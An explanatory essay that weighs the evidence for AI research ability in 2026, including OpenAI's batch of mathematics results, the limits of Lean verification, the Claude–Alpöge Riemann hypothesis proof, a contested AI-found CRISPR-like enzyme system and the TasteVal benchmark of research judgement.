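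If OpenAI drew up another list in the same way, 9% would be a reasonable forecast for the same model. It would be a poor forecast for any particular problem, because the model may be almost certain to solve one and have almost no chance of solving another. It also doesn't apply to problems of a different kind, such as how to reduce crime in a city, where people disagree about what would count as a solution.

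The roughly 3,600 problems without a result are weak evidence about what the model can't do. If it tried each problem once, a single failure is still consistent with a success rate of up to 95% on that problem, by the exact version of the rule of three. The model might have solved some of them with more attempts, more computation or advice from an expert.

The successes are more informative. One general procedure produced hundreds of results across most areas of mathematics, so nobody had to design a separate harness for each problem. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching many cases. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

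### What a proof checker can confirm

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

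None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Lean code makes an undetected error much less likely, as long as it states the right theorem.

The Xena post gives an example of how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. If someone writes this using Lean's standard type for whole numbers, which includes zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A proof would then be impossible, which would expose the mistake. A different mistake might make the statement much easier to prove than the intended one, and the checker would still accept the proof.

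The code may also cover only part of a paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper was about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who took "with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main result would have been mistaken.

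The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked much more thoroughly. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Several checking programs in different languages also accepted the proof.

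Such a check leaves no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. To judge how much credit the AI system deserves, we also need to know whether the idea was new, who chose the problem and how much people guided the work.

### Who did what in the Riemann proof

This result is unusually strong evidence because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, making this argument. By contrast, when a company tries 4,000 problems and reports solving 372, the solved problems may be the ones that happened to suit its model. The proof also surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had predicted one in 2035.

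People guided this work much more than they guided the October papers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, says in an account quoted by Mowshowitz that he had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting. He then steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

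Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. An older proof of a similar hypothesis, in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers, relies on repeated roots. In (*x* − 2)³, for instance, the root 2 occurs three times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated roots. Alpöge and Claude's approach imitates them with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link stands in for one repetition. Claude proposed that the chain should have √*X* links for a sum of length *X*, or a thousand links when *X* is a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

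So the result shows what Claude could do with an expert who knew where to look, but not whether Claude would have found the route alone. Number theorists had failed to find a route since 1859, so the expert's contribution probably wasn't enough by itself either. The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. A full record of the exchanges would let outsiders judge how specific the expert's suggestions were.

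It is harder to say how new the ideas were. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If he was right, the proof contains one of these. But versions written in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians have hardly begun to understand the argument. One of the first to comment said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it is at least partly an extraordinary combination of existing ideas.

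### How independent were the October results?

The October papers seem to be better evidence of what a model can do alone, since most came from a single prompt. However, a prompt could be one sentence stating the problem or several pages suggesting how to solve it. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

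OpenAI says that the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception to the standard procedure, and that a person edited the write-up. The result presumably took much more than three hours of computing, so it shouldn't count as an example of what one short run can achieve.

Leech and colleagues discuss its originality. The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers to study the primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Specialists already knew these methods, but nobody had combined them. The result is evidence of an ability to combine skills, which the small models in *OMEGA* mostly lacked.

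Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more generous and writes of clever new ideas in all 372 results. He also thinks mathematicians will be able to use these ideas to do all sorts of new things once they understand them. Until they do, calling the ideas clever and new is partly a guess, as it would be for human papers that nobody had finished reading.

### An enzyme system that someone may already have found

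In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology, where confirming a result is slower. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found what the company described as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend against viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September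 2026) reports Anthropic's answer that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team had no access to them.

An AI system's solution to a problem that people have already solved can still be evidence of its ability if their answer had not reached the system, even though scientific credit depends largely on who was first. Suppose that Anthropic's statement is complete and the agents found the enzymes using public data alone. The Copenhagen team would still deserve credit for finding them earlier, but the agents' success would be just as impressive as if no one had found them before. The human discovery would also help confirm that the agents had found something real.

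If details of the Copenhagen work did reach the agents, the case would resemble a test with leaked answers. If Anthropic's biologists had told the agents which enzymes looked promising, the biologists would deserve much of the credit for the discovery. Training records could help show whether the details leaked, and the dated instructions to the 950 agents would show how far people had narrowed the search. An outside team could also give the same instructions to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team shared anything.

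A computer can quickly confirm that a group of genes appears in a database, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and as of early October their function was unknown. The agents had therefore found a promising candidate, which is a smaller achievement than explaining how a biological system works. The task still differed from proving a theorem, because nobody could specify in advance exactly what the agents should find.

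### Choosing the next experiment

Most research depends on deciding what to try. If a team has thirty ideas for improving a model and enough computing power to test five, which five it chooses may matter more than how well it tests them. Researchers often call this judgement "taste".

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) measures research judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions from the results. The coding agent is the same in every test, so a model can't appear to have better judgement just because it is better at programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing for experiments. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled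 about every three months since December 2025.

The comparison is demanding, since a typical expert would have done worse than the best attempt. It is also the clearest evidence here that AI systems can excel even when no program can mark each answer right or wrong. A sensible experiment can still produce a disappointing result, so a researcher has to judge it by what it was likely to reveal.

Even so, the researchers chose the eight tasks and needed a measure for comparing the progress each attempt made. A scientist deciding whether to spend ten years studying memory or sleep has no such measure. The tasks also come from AI research, a field that AI companies know well and have strong reasons to train their models for. A similar result in ecology or history, where experiments are slow or impossible, would be stronger evidence of general ability.

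Williams raises the same doubt about mathematics. The intelligence required to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding, unlike proving a theorem, requires working out what people want without a formal statement of the problem. The couple may not know what they want until they see a plan they dislike, and the planner has to notice when the bride's father goes quiet about the budget.

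### Answering questions and asking them

Some people therefore see current systems as very good at solving problems that someone else has defined, but unproven at inventing questions or concepts. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Willison (2026), Tao predicted a similar division of labour. He described a "big mathematics" of large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

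The record so far fits this view, since Erdős, Riemann and other mathematicians posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. A plausible reason for this pattern is that developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a program can check, but no program can check whether a question is deep.

The best evidence against it is in the proofs. Hard problems usually can't be solved with the concepts used to state them, so the solver has to find better ones. Claude's chain of √*X* links is an example, since nobody had asked how long such a chain should be.

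One of the October papers offers another. It deals with whether an algorithm could tell, for any equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result was to find equations that pick out the whole numbers from among all the fractions, but nobody had managed it. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof doesn't need such equations. It relies instead on two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed at the time of their report. If the proof is correct, the model took a different approach rather than just carrying out a plan that people had left unfinished.

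People are also starting to build on the models' ideas. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to the partial Riemann result within days, and Alpöge's timeline of the steps towards the full proof begins with an OpenAI result from 6 October. Four other papers in the October release cite the partial result, but the same model wrote them, so they are weaker evidence of its value.

None of this shows that a system can find a good problem without being given a larger one first. But the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it can't. Companies mostly give their models problems with definite answers, partly because those make the most convincing announcements, so a model that could pose excellent questions would seldom have had the chance to show it.

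A direct test would be to have a model propose research questions in several fields. These would be mixed with questions from human experts, and other experts would choose which to work on without knowing who wrote them. ARC-AGI-4 is also supposed to test invention, but in tasks that take far less time. The experts' choices would be known within months, but it could take much longer to find out which questions were good. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis in passing in a short paper in 1859, and David Hilbert included it in his list of problems for the new century 41 years later.
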